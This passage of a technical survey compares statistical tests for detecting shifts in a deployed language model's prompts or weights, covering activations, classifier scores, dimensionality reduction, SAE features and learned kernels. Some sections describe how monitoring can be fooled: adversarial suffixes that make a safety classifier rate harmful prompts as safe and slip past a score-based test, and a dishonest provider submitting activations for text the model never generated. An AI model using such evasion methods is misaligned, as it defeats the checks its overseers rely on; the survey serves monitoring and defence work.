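Two representations with nearly the same information can need very different sample sizes. Representing the completions as characters loses almost no information, but it spreads the text over as many as 1,000 positions instead of 50. With 250 completions, the Hamming kernel's power fell from 1.00 to 0.62 for the watermark, from 0.93 to 0.38 for 4-bit weights, and from 0.79 to 0.30 for 8-bit weights. With 1,250 completions, it recovered to at least 0.96 for all three.

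Power also depended on the prompts and the model. For Llama-3 8B with 8-bit weights, power was 1.00 on French or Spanish passages but 0.11 on English ones. On the mixed-language passages, power to detect 8-bit weights was 1.00 for both 70-billion-parameter Llama models but 0.08 for Llama-3.1 8B. The median of 77.4% is therefore a poor guide to the power a customer would have against a particular change to a particular model.

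Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 code examples at a low learning rate. After 42 training steps, the test detected a difference more than half the time, even on unrelated Wikipedia passages. Activations collected before such an update would probably also stop being a valid reference.

They then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a significance level of 0.01, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An auditor with access to activations might have needed fewer queries, but none of these customers had it.

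### Comparing answers and activations on identical inputs

Karvonen and colleagues found that activations can reveal a changed model from far fewer tokens than outputs can. In their setup, a provider runs a model and a verifier repeats the computation on the same input with a trusted copy. Compressed activations from two tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit quantized model from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999). Matching that with output tokens took about 300 tokens and depended on the provider and verifier using the same random seed. Without a shared seed, Gao and colleagues used up to 12,500 tokens per sample.

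These figures do not apply to a shift test. The verifier compares two computations on identical inputs, so the differences between prompts, which make up most of the noise in a two-sample test, cancel out. A monitor gets this advantage only when it replays fixed prompts to check the model, not when it looks for a change in the prompts.

Replay results can vary even when the model and prompt stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers because the order of arithmetic operations varied between runs. Differences between types of chip can also widen the range of normal results. This noise is probably negligible in an ordinary shift test, where activations vary much more between prompts, but a replay test needs a threshold set on runs that include it.

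Activations also cannot prove that the model generated an answer, because a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it, and submit activations that match perfectly.

### Classifier scores against activations

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared tests on outputs with a test on activations from the same four classifiers, which score prompts for harmfulness. Two of the classifiers have 86 million parameters each, and the other two have 8 and 9 billion. The activations, which Leong calls embeddings, came from each classifier's penultimate layer and had 768 to 4,096 coordinates.

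The main comparison used 120 streams (four classifiers, three kinds of shift and ten random seeds). Each stream began with harmless prompts and switched abruptly to shifted ones. MMD on windows of 100 activations and a "betting" test on the scores both detected all 120 shifts. The betting test stakes a notional sum on each new score differing from the reference average and raises an alarm when the winnings are large enough.

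Both tests detected every shift, so the experiment cannot show which is more powerful. The classifier scores also had an unusual advantage, because the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, and these classifiers learn to detect that difference. A shift from coding questions to cooking questions might barely change a harmfulness score.

The detection times are not comparable either. The script ran MMD only on full windows that began at the change, so MMD always took 100 prompts. The test on the scores used a sliding window and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. It took 27.5 prompts on average.

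Leong also shows how unequal reference samples can distort a comparison. In a test where only 30% of prompts changed, the betting test detected all 10 shifts using the mean of 500 reference scores, while the KS test detected 4 of 10 using a reference of 100 scores. When given the same 500 scores, the KS test also detected all 10, and did so sooner.

In the larger benchmark, the KS test raised false alarms on 2.0% to 9.5% of unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. For MMD the range was 0% to 10%, but each classifier had only 30 windows, so 10% means three false alarms. A single score avoids the problem of high dimension but still responds to harmless changes in content, which had a larger effect than the choice of classifier. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the KS test's false-alarm rate on one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.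 Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%.

A test on classifier scores can also miss an attack. Leong used 22 prompts with suffixes that an attacker had optimised to make one classifier, DeBERTa, rate them as safe. The KS test on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. On Llama Guard, which the suffixes did not target, average scores rose sharply, but the test still detected the change in only 14 of 40 runs, partly because there were few attack prompts. In a separate experiment with 200 suffix prompts, a linear classifier separated DeBERTa's activations almost perfectly from those of normal prompts. This suggests that a test on activations could detect such attacks, although Leong did not run one on the 22 prompts.

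### Comparisons of text representations

Earlier studies compared representations of text without using the monitored model's activations. *DetAIL* (2022) describes a 2021 study that applied kernel, density-difference and KS tests to high-dimensional document embeddings. The 2021 study concluded that text needed its own drift detectors because existing ones were built for low-dimensional sensor data.

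*Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (Sodar and Sekseria, 2023) compared TF-IDF, Doc2vec and BERT representations of news articles. TF-IDF weights each word by how often it appears in a document and how rare it is elsewhere. Doc2vec is a small neural network that learns a vector for each document, and BERT is a pretrained language model. The reference sample held 15,000 articles without sports news, and the monitored samples held 5,000 articles with varying shares of sports news.

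With 10% sports news, every representation led to an alarm, so this experiment was also too easy to rank them by power. With no sports news, MMD on TF-IDF vectors still produced false alarms, with an average p-value of 0.00 over five repetitions, whereas BERT vectors caused none.

A likely explanation is that Sodar and Sekseria fitted the TF-IDF representation on the reference articles. The representation would then describe those articles slightly better than new ones, so the points in the two samples would not be interchangeable even without drift. Doc2vec, which also learned from the reference articles, had a fairly low average p-value of 0.07. Designers can avoid this problem by fitting the representation on separate data or using a pretrained one.

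*Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (Khaki, Aditya and colleagues, 2023) compared four text encoders by changing the balance between two classes of news articles or reviews. All four performed similarly, although the larger encoders and those trained to embed sentences tended to respond sooner. The comparison used the size of the MMD, which depends on the encoder's scale and noise, so it is weak evidence about statistical power.

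*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* comes closest to comparing measures of shift on real traffic. It used 192 pairs of prompt collections from WildChat, a public set of conversations with OpenAI's models. The collections in each pair differed in time, user group or location. The paper applied each measure to two sets of 1,000 prompts and used 72 random splits to estimate its value when there is no shift.

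Two of the measures, MAUVE and the Δ-score, use activations. MAUVE groups the activation vectors into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs. Values near 1 mean the samples are similar. It averaged 0.96 for random splits, 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 over time and 0.05 between locations. The Δ-score fell only from 0.50 for random splits to 0.47 between user groups. BLEU, a text feature that measures shared word sequences, fell from 0.57 to 0.49. Perplexity, an output that measures how poorly the model predicts the prompts, stayed closer to its random baseline. The paper suggests that pretraining had already made the new prompts easy to predict.

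MAUVE separated real shifts from random splits most clearly, but none of these measures had a threshold at a fixed false-alarm rate, so the results don't measure the power of a test. The two activation measures differed about as much from each other as from BLEU, so the choice of distance matters as well as the representation. For the shifts over time, the Δ-score was 0.50 with Llama3-8B's activations, which means no shift, but 0.42 with Qwen2.5-7B's. MAUVE gave similar values for both models.

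### How the layer and pooling rule affect power

For a mean shift, the weak-signal formula gives a direct way to compare layers. The required sample size is inversely proportional to

‖δ‖²/√Tr(Σ²),

so the designer should prefer the layer where this ratio is largest. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by two leaves the ratio unchanged, so it allows a fair comparison between layers with activations of very different sizes. The designer can estimate δ from a few hundred examples of a change that matters, using the estimate of ‖δ‖² that subtracts the expected noise. A layer with a ratio twice as large needs half as many prompts.

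The data-processing inequality also applies between layers, so a later layer's activations, taken over all tokens, hold no more information about the prompts than an earlier layer's. They may still separate topics or intentions better. The evidence for using middle layers comes mainly from embedding tasks, and we found no experiment that compared the power of a shift test across layers or pooling rules at a fixed significance level.

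The best pooling rule depends on how many tokens the change affects. Suppose half of each token's variance is shared across the prompt and the other half is independent noise. Averaging over 200 tokens removes nearly all of the independent half. If the change shifts every token equally, averaging needs about half as many prompts to detect it as using only the last token.

If the change moves only 10 of the 200 tokens, the average moves a twentieth as far, so averaging needs 400 times as many prompts. Using only the last token then takes about 200 times fewer prompts than averaging if that token's activation reflects the whole change, but the test has no power if the activation reflects none of it. The last token is therefore riskier, but it may be better for detecting a short instruction hidden in a long prompt.

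The designer should choose the layer and pooling rule before looking at the monitored batch, because picking the combination with the lowest p-value raises the false-alarm rate. Testing four layers, each at a quarter of the significance level, avoids this problem. It requires about 24% more prompts than testing only the best of the four at the full level. Testing only a layer whose ratio is half that of the best would double the number of prompts required.

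### The experiment that would settle the choice

We found no study that tests activations, embeddings and text features together at the same significance level and sample size. Recent studies more often fix the representation and vary the test. For example, *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compares five tests on embeddings of human-written and GPT-4-written abstracts. Most detected the difference with moderate sample sizes. The paper's own test, which counts how often a reference point's nearest neighbour is another reference point, kept the correct false-alarm rate only with a threshold set by permutation.

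A direct comparison would start with one large pool of real prompts and record, for each prompt, activations at several layers with two pooling rules, an embedding, a dozen text features, and the model's answers. The experimenters would then introduce the same changes for every representation, including a new topic, a new style, an attack that affects a few tokens, light fine-tuning, quantization, and a higher sampling temperature.

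Every test should use a permutation threshold at α = 0.05, the same reference sample and the same monitored prompts, with sample sizes from about 100 to 5,000. The shifts have to be small enough that power lies between 20% and 90% for most of that range, because the methods tied on the easy shifts in Leong's and in Sodar and Sekseria's experiments. The comparison should report how many prompts each representation needs for 80% power and its false-alarm rate on two trusted weeks of ordinary traffic.

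Until someone runs it, a designer can run a smaller version with their own prompts and the planted shifts described earlier. A reasonable starting set of monitors is a few text features for changes the designer can name, a test on averaged middle-layer activations for changes they can't, and a small set of fixed prompts, replayed regularly, to check the model and its sampling.

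## Reducing the number of coordinates before testing

A test on 4,096 coordinates picks up noise from all of them, so designers often compress each activation to a few dozen numbers first. This removes noise but can also remove the shift.

### When reduction helps

Suppose the noise is equal and uncorrelated and the mean shift is weak. With all d coordinates, the test's signal-to-noise ratio is nΨ²/√(8d). If the designer keeps k directions, and they hold a share ρ of the squared length of the shift, the ratio becomes nρΨ²/√(8k). Reduction therefore pays only if

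ρ > √(k/d).

With d = 4,096 and k = 64, reducing the coordinates improves power only if the 64 directions contain more than one eighth of the squared shift. If they contain all of it, the test needs about 640 prompts per sample instead of the 4,600 calculated earlier. If they contain none of it, the test can't detect the shift at any sample size.

Directions picked at random hold a share of k/d on average, which is always below the break-even share:

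| Directions kept, of 4,096 | Share needed to break even | Average share in random directions | Increase in samples with random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 16-fold |
| 64 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 8-fold |
| 256 | 25% | 6.3% | 4-fold |
| 1,024 | 50% | 25% | 2-fold |

When the variances differ, keeping only some directions raises power if they hold more than a share √(Tr(Σₖ²)/Tr(Σ²)) of the squared shift, where Σₖ is the covariance matrix within the kept directions. In the earlier example of one outlier coordinate with variance 900, dropping the outlier raises power if the other 4,095 coordinates hold more than about 7% of the squared shift. Keeping only the outlier raises power if it holds more than 99.7%.

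The rule applies to mean shifts. Using fewer coordinates can also help a Gaussian kernel detect other kinds of change, because distances between points then vary more.

### Random projection

A random projection multiplies each activation by a k × d matrix of random numbers. It takes little compute and needs no training data. After rescaling by √(d/k), it approximately preserves distances between points, including the length of a shift, but the rescaling also increases the noise in each coordinate by the same factor.

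The loss is smaller when a few directions account for most of the variance. If r is the effective number of directions defined earlier, a random projection multiplies the required sample size by about √(1 + r/k). With r = 50 and k = 64, the test needs about a third more samples. The factor is never below 1, so for a plain mean-difference test a random projection can reduce computation but not the number of samples needed.

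Reducing the number of coordinates can save data when combined with rescaling. Hotelling's T² test, the classical test for a difference in means, divides out the covariance of the data, which is impossible when there are more coordinates than points. Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011), in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, therefore project the data to half as many dimensions as there are points and apply Hotelling's test there. They prove that, for a shift in a random direction, this beats Chen and Qin's mean-difference test once the total number of points exceeds r by a large enough constant factor.

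In the outlier example, r is only about 31, so projection is the better choice under the theorem. With 500 prompts per sample and a shift outside the outlier, the paper's formulas imply that the projected test has about 3.5 times the signal-to-noise ratio of the plain test. But dropping the outlier from the plain test raises its signal-to-noise ratio 14-fold. Random projection is more useful when the high-variance directions are too numerous or too hard to estimate to be removed individually.

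The result also depends on which random matrix is drawn. With k = 64, the share of the squared shift that survives has a standard deviation across draws of about 18% of its mean. *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean* (Ouyang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) runs Hotelling's test on several projections, converts each p-value p to tan(π(0.5 − p)), and averages the results. A very small p-value becomes a very large number, so one projection with a strong result can be enough for the combined test to reject. The threshold comes from a formula instead of permutations, but the proof assumes Gaussian data whose variances stay within fixed bounds, which is doubtful for activations because of their outlier coordinates.

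### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference data vary most. Keeping the top k directions preserves as much variance as any k directions can, but that variance is noise when testing for a shift. A direction is useful if the shift along it is large compared with the variance along it.

*Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (Tveten, 2019) analyzes the case of two correlated coordinates. If each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the top principal component has variance 1.8 and the bottom one 0.2. When one coordinate's mean moves by 1, both components move by the same amount, so the shift relative to the variance is nine times larger in the bottom component. When both means move by 1 in the same direction, the shift is entirely in the top component, and a test on the bottom one would miss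 it.

In Tveten's simulations with 20 and 100 coordinates, the lowest-variance components were on average the most sensitive to changes in means, variances and correlations. Tveten drew the correlations and the changes at random, and the results varied widely around that average. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) therefore proposes simulating the kind of change the designer expects and keeping the components that respond most to it.

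Changes in prompts are probably less random than that. In the earlier example, where medical prompts start at 5% of traffic, they add about 19 to the variance along the direction that separates them from other prompts. The variance along every other direction is 1. The top component from PCA on 1,500 separate reference prompts would hold about 87% of the squared shift when medical prompts become more common. To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, a test on that component alone would need about 1,100 prompts per sample, compared with 1,900 for a test on all the activations.

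A topic that is absent from the reference data adds no variance there, so PCA may discard the direction that represents it. The top components are therefore reasonable for detecting changes in the mix of familiar prompts but poor for detecting new kinds of prompt.

Directions chosen for a purpose can work much better than directions chosen for their variance. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho et al., 2026) tracked the mean activation of four language models during fine-tuning and tried to predict when they became broadly harmful. It computed seven directions by contrasting activations under opposite system prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones. At a false-positive rate of 2.0%, a monitor using these directions missed 1.8% of 217 dangerous checkpoints, while one using seven principal components missed 18.0%. A monitor using seven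 random directions missed 43.9%. All these monitors were trained on labelled examples of harmful behaviour, so the figures measure how well each set of directions predicts harm and are only indirect evidence about the power of a two-sample test.

### Autoencoders and classifier outputs

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. It can follow curved structure that PCA misses. Like PCA, though, it may leave out a small detail that matters for the shift, because it is trained to reconstruct the reference data accurately. It can also give new inputs the same codes as reference inputs.

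Another option is to test a classifier's outputs, which reduce each input to one probability per class. Lipton and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as black-box shift detection. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) states that if only the class proportions can change and the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible, the distribution of inputs changes exactly when the distribution of predictions does.

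The confusion matrix gives the probability of each prediction for each true class. Multiplying it by the true class proportions gives the predicted proportions, so if the matrix is invertible, two different sets of true proportions cannot produce the same predicted proportions. A classifier that predicts "medical" for 30% of prompts regardless of their content has a matrix that is not invertible, and its predicted proportions stay the same when the true proportions change.

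The guarantee does not cover changes within a class. If coding prompts switch from Python to Rust, a classifier that recognises coding prompts may give the same outputs. An attacker can also design inputs that leave the outputs unchanged, as the suffixes in Leong's experiments did. Rabanser and colleagues state that their approach is not a defence against worst-case attacks.

### One test per coordinate

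The designer can also test each coordinate separately instead of reducing their number, commonly with the KS test. At a level of 0.05, 4,096 such tests would flag about 205 coordinates on average in an unchanged batch. The Bonferroni correction tests each coordinate at level α/d, here 0.05/4,096 or about 0.000012, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most α. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) notes that drift-detection pipelines rarely include such corrections.

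The strict threshold reduces power less than one might expect, because the tails of the normal distribution fall off so fast. To be significant, a coordinate's mean has to move by 4.4 standard errors instead of 2. The table gives the number of prompts needed in each sample for 80% power against a shift with Ψ² = 0.1, divided equally among some of 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates. Each test compares means.

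| Coordinates that move | One test per coordinate | Joint test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 540 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 2,200 | 4,600 |
| 30 | 4,500 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 9,800 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 4,600 |
| 4,096 | 85,000 | 4,600 |

Separate tests have more power when fewer than about 30 coordinates move, because the noise in the other coordinates doesn't affect them. If many coordinates move slightly, the joint test has more power because it adds up evidence too weak to be significant in any one of them. A designer who doesn't know which to expect can run both at level 0.025, which takes about 13% more prompts than the joint test alone and about 6% more than the separate tests alone. Ouyang and colleagues take a similar approach by adding a term to their statistic that is negligible when nothing has changed but large when a few coordinates move a lot.

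The total shift is fixed throughout the table. If every coordinate shifts substantially, testing each one separately also works well. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found KS tests with the Bonferroni correction very suitable for that case.

Testing each coordinate separately has no power against a change that affects only the relationship between coordinates. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the relationship between variables drifted until a classifier's precision fell substantially, but KS tests on the individual variables never gave a p-value near 0.05.

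In *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025) tested every activation in three small networks that classify handwritten digits. For each activation, they compared histograms of its values on 500 validation images and 500 test images, using 30 bins and a significance level of 0.01, and repeated this for 20 subsets. An activation passed if more than half of its tests showed no significant difference. When they inverted the images' colours, accuracy fell from about 90% to 5–11%, and at most 0.5% of the activations passed.

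On unchanged test images, however, only 60% to 77% of the activations passed, when nearly all should have. A likely reason is that the goodness-of-fit test treats the validation histogram as exact, although it also comes from a sample of 500. If all the bins are well filled, this doubles the statistic's average from 29 to 58, above the alarm threshold of 49.6. A two-sample version of the test, or a permutation threshold, would avoid this problem. The pass rate still fell along with accuracy as the images became noisier, so it may be useful as a descriptive measure, but its false-alarm rate is unknown.

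### What Failing Loudly found, and what changed

Rabanser and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of these methods, on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets. They reduced each image to 32 numbers with PCA, a sparse random projection, or an autoencoder, or to ten class probabilities with a classifier. They then tested for shift at α = 0.05, using either KS tests with the Bonferroni correction or MMD with a permutation test.

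The shifts included added noise, rotated and zoomed images, adversarial images, the removal of one class, and combinations of these, and most of them affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000, with a limit of 1,000 for MMD. The table gives the share of shifts detected:

| Reduction | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 images | KS, 10,000 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
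| None | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| PCA | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Random projection | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Trained autoencoder | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Classifier probabilities | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Separate KS tests on the classifier's probabilities performed best overall. PCA did no better than skipping reduction, although its 32 components held about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10. That concentration of variance explains why random projection lost so little. An autoencoder with random weights did about as well as the trained one, so learning to reconstruct images seems not to have helped.

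The classifier's advantage disappeared with MMD. Most of its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so MMD probably responds mainly to the mix of predicted classes. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect small losses of confidence.

Removing images of one class was among the hardest shifts to detect, even though black-box shift detection has a guarantee for this kind of shift. KS tests on the probabilities detected it in 40% of cases with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. The guarantee ensures that the outputs change, but the change may be too small to detect in a sample. The rankings also depend on the mix of shifts tested and on only five random splits of the data.

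*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) keeps the KS tests and the Bonferroni correction but replaces the classifier's outputs with a summary of its activations. For each input, it multiplies every activation in a layer by each of its outgoing weights, which gives a matrix called an activation graph. It averages these matrices over training images of each class and represents a new input by the distance from its matrix to each class average, so ten classes give ten numbers. Each distance simplifies to an ordinary distance between activations in which coordinates with stronger outgoing weights count for more.

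Averaged over datasets, shifts and intensities, this gave more power at every sample size:

| Images per sample | Activation graphs | Classifier outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 40.7% | 24.7% |
| 1,000 | 80.4% | 59.2% |

The gap in power between activation graphs and outputs was largest for changes that barely affect predictions. With 100 MNIST images, half of them strongly blurred, the power was 92% for activation graphs and 5% for outputs. Part of the gap may come from the thresholds. For the weakest shifts, the test on outputs raised an alarm in about 0.0% of runs. Random alarms at the 5% level would occur in 5% of runs, so the threshold for outputs was probably too strict. A permutation threshold would make the comparison fairer.

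As Arnal and colleagues had expected, activation graphs brought no improvement when only the class proportions changed, because the outputs already summarise the network's information about the class. On Fashion-MNIST, the last dense layer gave slightly less power than the outputs (44.9% against 46.2%), but the third-to-last gave more (53.7%). Combining activation graphs with the outputs gave unimpressive results, which Arnal and colleagues attribute to the stricter Bonferroni correction. But going from 10 to 20 coordinates should require only about 12% more samples, so the outputs probably added little new information.

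The later results therefore weaken the case for using classifier outputs by default, at least for shifts that do not change the predicted class. Both studies used image classifiers with about ten classes. A language model's activations have no comparable set of classes unless the designer defines one, such as a list of topics.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation into a vector with more coordinates, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. Each coordinate, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable concept. The SAE computes the features from the activation, so it cannot add information.

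A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may still help by concentrating the shift. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. A shift along that direction can be spread over thousands of coordinates, which is the worst case for testing each coordinate separately. If one SAE feature responds to the concept, the same shift moves a single coordinate.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared collections of text this way, using an SAE with 65,536 features trained on Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded how often each feature was active in each collection and listed the features with the largest differences. When they compared answers from Grok-4 with those from nine other models, they found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often, by 20 percentage points. Because a separate model processes the text, the features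 stay comparable when the monitored model is updated.

The method ranks differences but does not test whether they are larger than chance. With a Bonferroni correction for 65,536 features, a feature has to differ by about 4.9 standard errors. Two earlier examples show what that costs:

| Change | One test per SAE feature | Joint test on activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A familiar topic rises from 5% to 8% of prompts | 4,500 | 1,900 |
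| A new kind of prompt makes up 1% | 2,600 | 11,500 |

The figures are the number of prompts each sample needs for 80% power. They hold if one feature is active for exactly the prompts in question and the mean activation of those prompts lies 20 standard deviations from the rest. SAE features do best with the new kind of prompt because a feature that was never active before can be detected after about 22 occurrences.

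*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found, across 27 SAEs and eight language models, that rewording a prompt can activate a different combination of features even when the request stays the same. Some of these changes recur in a consistent direction, so a change in how users phrase the same requests could trigger an alarm. One concept may also be split among several features.

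We found no study that measured the power of a two-sample test on SAE features at a fixed false-alarm rate, and results on related tasks are mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) scored single images by comparing their SAE features with the average for the predicted class. For images of unfamiliar kinds, the average AUC on a vision transformer was 0.924, against 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. On an older type of network, the gain was only from 0.893 to 0.896.

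In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), classifiers built on SAE features often generalized worse to shifted prompts than logistic regression on the activations. The SAE monitor that Nghiem and colleagues tested missed 31.8% of dangerous checkpoints, although it had only 256 features. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) finds that simpler methods, which prompt a language model to describe the differences, are competitive with a close variant of Jiang and colleagues' method.

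SAE features are therefore better used alongside a joint test than in place of it. A designer with a list of worrying concepts can also test only the matching features. With 20 features instead of 65,536, detecting the rise from 5% to 8% takes about 2,000 prompts per sample instead of 4,500.

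## Learning a kernel from part of the data

The reduction methods so far require the tester to choose directions in advance. With a learned kernel, the tester instead uses part of both samples to find a similarity function that separates them, then tests for a shift on the rest. The tester can't reuse the training points in the test, so learning a kernel increases power only if the better kernel makes up for the smaller test sample.

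### Split, train, freeze, test

Liu and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on deep kernels, use a procedure that Sutherland and others had proposed in 2017:

1. Split each sample at random into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training parts, adjust the kernel's parameters to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its estimated standard deviation.
3. Freeze the kernel.
4. Run the permutation test with the frozen kernel on the test parts.

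The split protects the false-alarm rate. A kernel tuned to separate two particular samples will usually separate them better than it separates their reshuffles, even when nothing has changed. A permutation test on the training points would therefore raise too many alarms, unless the tester retrained the kernel for every reshuffle. On fresh points the frozen kernel behaves like any fixed kernel, and the usual guarantee holds. (The paper's printed algorithm leaves out the two added ones in the p-value, which a monitor should put back.)

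The ratio in step 2 is called the power criterion. For a fixed kernel and large n, the MMD² estimate is roughly normal around the true value with standard deviation σ/√n, and the permutation threshold for n times the estimate settles at a constant r. The power is then approximately

Φ(√n·MMD²/σ − r/(√n·σ)).

As n grows, the first term dominates, so the best kernel has the largest J = MMD²/σ. Maximising MMD² alone would not work, because scaling up the kernel increases MMD² without changing the test.

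To compute σ, the paper pairs each reference point with a monitored point and defines

Hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ).

The MMD² estimate is the average of Hᵢⱼ over i ≠ j. We get σ² by averaging Hᵢⱼ over j for each i and multiplying the variance of those averages by four.

This criterion describes large samples. It can be inaccurate for a weak shift in many coordinates because σ leaves out a part of the estimate's variance that shrinks as 1/n². With 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, Ψ² = 0.1 and 4,600 prompts per sample, the omitted part is about nine times as large as the part that σ measures. The exact J would be as high for a nearly linear kernel on all 4,096 coordinates as for one on only the few that shift. However, the paper's estimate of σ² is biased upwards by a term of the same kind, which restores the penalty for noisy coordinates.

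### The deep kernel

A Gaussian kernel treats every region of the space alike. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with nine clusters that have the same centres in both samples. The clusters are round in one sample and stretched in the other, each in its own way. No single bandwidth suits all nine. Their deep kernel can vary from place to place:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε)·κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε]·q(x, y).

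φ is a neural network that turns each point into a vector of features, and κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features. Together they provide most of the kernel's ability to distinguish the samples, because the network can move points apart where the samples differ and merge points where they don't.

**q** is a Gaussian kernel on the original points. It keeps the network from treating two very distant points as similar.

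**ε** is a number between 0 and 1 that puts some weight on q alone. This weight keeps the kernel characteristic even if training goes badly and φ maps different points to the same features, so the test can still detect any change given enough data.

Training adjusts the network's weights, both bandwidths, and ε together. For data without known structure, the paper suggests a five-layer network about 3d units wide. At d = 4,096, that network would have more than 500 million weights, with only a few thousand prompts to fit them. Activations already come from a large trained network, so a much smaller φ, or a single linear layer, is a more sensible start.

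### How much data to train on

Liu and colleagues prove that, with n training points, the largest error in the estimated criterion over a family of kernels shrinks as n^(−1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. They also prove that if one kernel in the family is uniquely the best, the learned kernel converges to it as n grows. These results cover a single bandwidth, weighted sums of fixed kernels, and deep kernels.

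The error bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and its explicit form contains a constant above 2,000, so it is too loose to be useful for a network trained on a few thousand prompts. It also holds only if the optimiser finds the maximum.

The same analysis implies that, with N points in total, the training part should grow in proportion to (N√(log N))^(3/4), so its share of the data should fall as N grows. If half is right for 2,000 points, about 31% is right for 20,000. The constant of proportionality is unknown, but it is larger when the kernel family is harder to learn or the shift is smaller.

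### Why a classifier test is nearly a special case

A classifier two-sample test uses the same split. The tester trains a classifier to tell reference points from monitored points, then measures its accuracy on the test parts. If nothing has changed, the two sets of points follow the same distribution, so the expected accuracy is 50%.

Let f(x) be the classifier's score, with positive scores meaning "reference", and define a kernel that equals 1/4 when f(x) and f(y) are both positive and 0 otherwise. Under this kernel, MMD is half the difference between the shares of positive scores in the two samples. This equals the distance of the classifier's accuracy from 1/2, so the classifier test is an MMD test with this kernel. It is only nearly a special case of the deep kernel test because the classifier is trained to minimise a classification loss, while the deep kernel is trained to maximise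 the power criterion.

Accuracy ignores how confident the classifier is. For a small Gaussian shift along a known direction, a test that counts only the signs of the scores needs π/2 (about 1.57) times as many test points as one that compares the average scores. A variant of the classifier test compares the averages, which corresponds to the kernel f(x)·f(y).

Training also fixes less in a deep kernel than in a classifier. It fixes only the kernel's features, and MMD then uses the function of those features that best separates the test points, whereas a classifier applies the one function it learned in training.

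A classifier gives every point a score, which helps in investigating an alarm. Particle physicists use these tests to look for signals that no theory predicted, and *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) describes how they plot the features of the highest-scoring events. According to the paper, plotting one feature at a time may not reveal an anomaly in the correlation between features.

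### What learned kernels gained on images and physics data

CIFAR-10.1 is a set of about 2,000 images collected to imitate the CIFAR-10 test set. Image classifiers are less accurate on it, but its creators found no significant difference between the two sets with a classifier test. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 images from each set and tested on 1,031, at α = 0.05. The deep kernel detected a difference in 74.4% of runs, compared with 31.6% for a Gaussian kernel with its bandwidth optimised for power. The classifier test based on accuracy detected a difference in 45.2% of runs, and the one based on average scores in 52.9%.

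They also compared real handwritten digits from MNIST with digits from a generative model. With 400 images per sample, the deep kernel's power was 0.996, against 0.363 for the optimised Gaussian kernel and 0.646 for classifier accuracy. On the Higgs data, which consist of four measurements from simulated particle collisions, the deep kernel was only slightly ahead, with a power of 0.699 against 0.659 for the Gaussian kernel at 5,000 points.

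These comparisons don't show the power lost by setting aside data to train the deep kernel, because the Gaussian kernel's tests also left out a training part. A designer who fixes a reasonable Gaussian bandwidth in advance can test on all the data. The last column below shows the Gaussian kernel with twice as many test points, which is the fair comparison if the training and test parts were equally large.

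| Data | Test points per sample, N | Deep kernel, N | Gaussian kernel, N | Gaussian kernel, 2N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 200 | 0.555 | 0.188 | 0.363 |
| MNIST | 400 | 0.996 | 0.363 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 0.744 | 0.316 | about 0.74 (calculated) |
| Higgs | 1,000 | 0.113 | 0.132 | 0.291 |
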